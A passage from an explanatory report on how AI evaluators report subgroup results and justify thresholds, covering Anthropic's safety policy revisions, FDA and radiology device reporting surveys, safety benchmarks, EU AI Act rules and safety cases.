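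The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated AI research, the recommendations include security that can withstand very well-resourced attackers, but the company does not commit to meeting them unless its competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That is a serious argument, and a company can't solve the problem alone. But under this policy, a model can cross a threshold without the full set of recommended safeguards becoming compulsory.

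As a safeguard, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry, since each company can point to the others.

The thresholds have also changed as models improved. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for both AI research and new biological weapons since the previous report. An older version of the policy had a lower threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could do the work of a junior researcher. The staff survey about Opus 4.6 was on this question. The current policy has only the higher threshold, for replacing the entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress, although Anthropic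 writes that it may be sensible to add earlier ones.

A company may revise a threshold to correct it. If the old wording described an ability that turned out to be harmless, keeping it would waste effort and make people take the whole framework less seriously. A revision is suspicious when the company loosens a threshold because a model is about to cross it. Outsiders cannot always tell these cases apart, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

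Anthropic makes its changes easier to check. Anthropic (2026) publishes old versions of its policy with marked-up copies that show every change, and it told investors in November that it had met one of its thresholds. But readers also need to know which test results the company had seen when it made each change. Anthropic has promised to try not to weaken the goals in its safety roadmap merely because it can't achieve them. It could extend that promise to its thresholds and publish, with each revision, how its latest models would have done under the old wording.

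## How often evaluators report slices and justify thresholds, and what rules require

The cases so far became known because something went wrong or somebody looked closely, so they are poor evidence of how common the two errors are. Surveys of published evaluations are better evidence, but most of them count how many evaluators described the people in the test, which is much less demanding than reporting results for each group or giving a reason for a threshold.

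### What medical device makers and researchers report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,247 medical devices that use AI by May 2025, according to Bissoto and colleagues. They cite a review of the public summaries of 692 devices, reporting that fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% on "age subgroups". The phrase "age subgroups" overstates what the review measured, which was whether a summary gave any information about patients' ages. A summary could count by stating only an age range, with no results for any age group, so the share with results by age may be much smaller.

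Reporting may be better for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that race or ethnicity was reported for 15.5% of 168 devices from 2024, and sex for 43.5%. But the surveys evidently use different definitions, since the review of 692 devices found some demographic information for 22%, while *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found it for only 4.5%. The latter also notes that a summary may omit information that the manufacturer gave the FDA. A missing breakdown therefore doesn't prove that nobody did one, though a hospital can't use results that only the regulator has seen.

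Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 peer-reviewed studies of 252 commercial radiology products for *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*.

| Patient feature | Studies that gave the number of patients in each group | Studies that also gave results for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |
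| Any of these | 392 | 77 |

Only 14% of all the studies did both for at least one feature. Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report results by group. Manufacturer funding also made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

They also calculated how low a group's sensitivity could be when results aren't broken down by group, using the same arithmetic as the earlier table of highest possible error rates. Across studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays, average sensitivity was 84% and women made up 47% of patients. If women also made up 47% of the true cases, sensitivity among women could be as low as 66%. For a group with 14% of the true cases, sensitivity could be zero. These are mathematical limits, and the real gaps are probably much smaller. Lunit's program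 was the most studied product, and 16 of its 34 studies reported results for at least one group.

Requiring every study to report results for each subgroup would not always help, because many studies are too small. Walston and colleagues estimated how many patients a study of tuberculosis software needs to measure sensitivity separately for men and women. They judged that 14 of 21 data sets might be too small. One had 1,232 patients, 10% of whom had tuberculosis. At that rate, the study needed about 2,800 patients.

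Non-demographic slices also get little attention. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the Japanese-approved products it examined gave results by age, sex or ethnicity, and only three gave results by scanner manufacturer. One of the three, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on one manufacturer's scanners and 69% on another's. Its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient. Hospitals usually know which scanners they own, so they could use these figures directly.

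### What model developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published when they released a general-purpose model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scores the reporting on seven subjects, including disparate performance, meaning that a model works better for some groups of people than for others.

| Score | What the source contains |
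|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the subject |
| 1 | A vague mention |
| 2 | Concrete results, with little about the method |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the results in context |

Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 across the seven subjects, while third-party reporting averaged 2.64. Of the 186 release reports, 121 (65%) contained nothing on disparate performance.

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates how much more careful outside evaluators are than developers. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so studies that ignored a subject were rarely counted, while release reports that ignored it scored zero. The published averages imply that the 65 release reports that mentioned disparate performance scored about 2 on it. Outsiders' scores for the largest developers were close to 3. So when developers cover the subject, they usually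 report real results but say too little about the method. The more common problem is that they leave the subject out.

The scores measure only detail, so a thorough account of a bad test can still earn a 3. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten representatives of model developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

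### How often anyone gives a reason for a threshold

No published survey appears to count how often evaluators give a reason for a pass mark. A few come close.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on the share of answers that pass or fail, which counts a rude reply the same as a recipe for poison. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, a choice similar to setting a pass mark, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their creators' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

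Yu and colleagues suggest a calculation that could help to justify a pass mark. It multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, using refusal rates from one benchmark and request shares from a collection of real conversations.

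| Kind of request | Not refused | Share of all requests | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1 in 650 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 1 in 110 |

The last column applies the formula to the published inputs. For violence and sexual content, the paper reports different results, which match the formula only if the two request shares are swapped. With or without the swap, the frequencies differ by a factor of several hundred or more, which one would not expect from the refusal rates alone.

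Used alone, though, this calculation would repeat the error of averaging. Self-harm would look negligible because such requests are rare, even though a bad answer to one could lead to a death. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend combining likelihood with severity, but this requires a justified severity scale, which most benchmarks lack.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. To get full credit on thresholds, a developer must state which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, briefly justify those scores, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test.

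In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine to produce a different verdict. Three reports from spring 2025 are too few to establish a rate, but Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available.

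They also give an example of why a cut-off needs to come with a description of the test. On a virology test in which the model picked one answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers used their recommended version, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A cut-off of 50% would have flagged both models on the easier version and neither on the harder one.

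Company safety frameworks are no better on this point. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 50% on justifying its claim that it would notice if its safeguards fell below their required level.

### What rules and guidance require

The main legal texts and official guidance do ask for slices, reasons or both, but they differ in force.

| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
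| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy for specific groups, and thresholds defined before testing | Binding, with fines |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Criteria for acceptable risk, with a justification | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | Performance in relevant patient subgroups | Recommendation |
| NIST draft on testing language models (2026) | A stated objective, a suitable benchmark and careful reporting | Voluntary |

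The EU AI Act classes many hiring tools and medical devices as high-risk. Their providers must document the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. They must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act doesn't set the values, and the full documentation goes to the authorities, not to the public. Because the accuracy requirement refers to groups of people, it covers patients without a chest drain more clearly than it covers situations such as blurred photographs.

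These duties are too new to have an enforcement record. The Act originally scheduled them for August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Even on the original timetable, regulators would have had at most a few months to act.

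The code of practice is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those who sign it agree to describe and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, which is close to a documented rationale. They normally define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. A developer who doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's binding duties, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission's power to fine these developers began a year later, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will judge a weak justification.

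In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance has no legal force by itself. But binding regulations for several classes of radiology software require a test set with enough cases from important cohorts, such as patients with other diseases, to estimate performance in each. The FDA can refuse to authorise a device that falls short, but it doesn't normally publish refusals, so outsiders can't tell how often it refuses. NIST has no such power over developers of language models, and its draft doesn't specify what score is good enough.

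Journals can also impose requirements. *Reporting and Methodological Observations on Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Studies*, an editorial in a medical AI journal, tells authors to document the decision threshold and justify its value. It adds that the common default of 0.5 is not always a good choice.

A binding rule achieves little without effective checks, as the state audit of New York City's Local Law 144 suggests.

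### A threshold that lawmakers chose themselves

The EU AI Act also contains a number of its own. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb gives

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Two trillion more tokens would take it just above. The developer would then have to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them.

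The Act's preamble says operations are counted because they were a relevant approximation of a model's abilities when the law took effect, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. In its published answers to questions about the law, the Commission explained that the figure captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Gemini, whose abilities nobody yet understood well. That reason ties the threshold to the market in 2023 rather than to an amount of harm.

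Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support thresholds based on computing power. Better data and methods allow small models to outperform older, larger ones, and developers can add abilities after the main training run. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. A developer near the threshold could also stop just short of it, as with any pass mark.

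Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, accept that computing power is a rough proxy but defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, with almost no effort, whereas tests of dangerous abilities are slow and need a finished model. They argue that the threshold should select models for closer examination, not decide which safeguards they need.

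The law partly follows this approach. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Like the four-fifths rule, the threshold mainly determines who has to supply more evidence, so a false alarm does fairly little harm. A missed model is a bigger problem, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, and the Commission may not know to look.

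The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The threshold should rise as more developers pass 10²⁵ if it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, but fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to mark a level of ability. The law's recorded reasoning includes both purposes, so until someone decides which matters more, a company that wants a higher threshold and a critic who wants a lower one can both cite it.

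### How a safety case handles a threshold

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to AI in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Each case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, as in the software engineers' definition of assurance. Lee and colleagues also provide reusable patterns, including one for accepting risk based on a threshold, and stress the need for a well-defined comparator, such as the system or the people now doing the job.

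Suppose a city's repair line receives thousands of written messages, a few of which report gas leaks. The city wants software to flag those messages so an engineer reads them at once. Staff flag them now, and in a check of 1,000 leak reports they missed 40, or 4%.

1. **Claim.** The software misses leak reports no more often than staff do, in both English and Spanish. The claim covers only the version tested.
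2. **Comparator.** Staff missed 4%, but after allowing for chance, their true rate could be as low as 3%.
3. **Threshold.** The city sets the limit at 3%, so that software which meets it is very unlikely to be worse than staff. The limit applies to the high end of the software's plausible range, separately for each language.
4. **Evidence.** The city tests the software on old messages, with the results below.
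5. **Argument.** The city compares each result with the limit and explains what follows for the claim.

| Language | Leak reports tested | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 15 | 2.3% |
| Spanish | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| Both | 1,060 | 15 | 2.2% |

The combined and English results are both below 3%. The Spanish result is not, even though the software made no mistakes, because 60 reports are too few to bring it below that threshold. The city therefore limits the claim to English and leaves Spanish messages to staff. By the 3/n rule, it could extend the claim to Spanish after 100 Spanish leak reports with no misses, or about 160 with one miss.

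The city also needs a limit on false alarms, since software that flagged every message would miss nothing. It must also decide what would reopen the case. Lee and colleagues note that many organisations build on a language model owned by another company, which may change it without notice. The test results would then apply to software the city no longer uses.

The comparison with how well staff did before is the weakest part of this argument. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers often infer that a system is safe by comparing it with people or systems that nobody certified. If the city receives 500 leak reports a year, a 3% miss rate means that engineers don't read 15 of them right away. Whether that is tolerable depends on how long those reports wait and what happens in the meantime, not on the staff's past performance.

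### Reasons written after the results

One objection to all these requirements is that developers will write their reasons after seeing the results. A developer who has seen a score of 91% can easily justify a pass mark of 90%. The developer can also choose among measures. If there are five defensible ways to score a system, and each has an independent 30% chance of giving a good result, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. The developer can then write a sincere-sounding explanation of why that measure matters most. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that drawing attention to gaps in reporting could encourage superficial compliance.

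Developers can respond by fixing the criteria before the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a laboratory troubleshooting test on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer first registers with an outside body that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence for it, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. Others would then notice if the developer changed the threshold afterwards.

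Some of Anthropic's tests stopped being informative, which shows the problem with treating criteria set in advance as binding. Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers publish in advance which results would indicate a higher risk, but may later depart from that list. A developer could still choose a threshold that is easy to meet, so setting a criterion in advance is not evidence that the reason behind it is good.

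Outside reviewers can examine the reason itself and see details that would be dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold these details if an independent body confirms that it has checked them. Outside review is still uncommon among AI companies, and Stelling and colleagues scored none of them above 50% on having third parties replicate their evaluations. Reviewers paid by the developer may also be reluctant to fail a client, as the audits of hiring tools in New York suggest.

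Publishing results lets people with no stake in them check them. New York law requires employers to post their audit results, which allowed researchers to discover that one audit had used randomly generated scores. But companies that choose what to publish can leave out anything embarrassing, and one developer told Reuel and colleagues that this happens with environmental impact. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith. That could help with voluntary reports, but where a breakdown by group is compulsory, regulators also have to treat a missing one as a failure.
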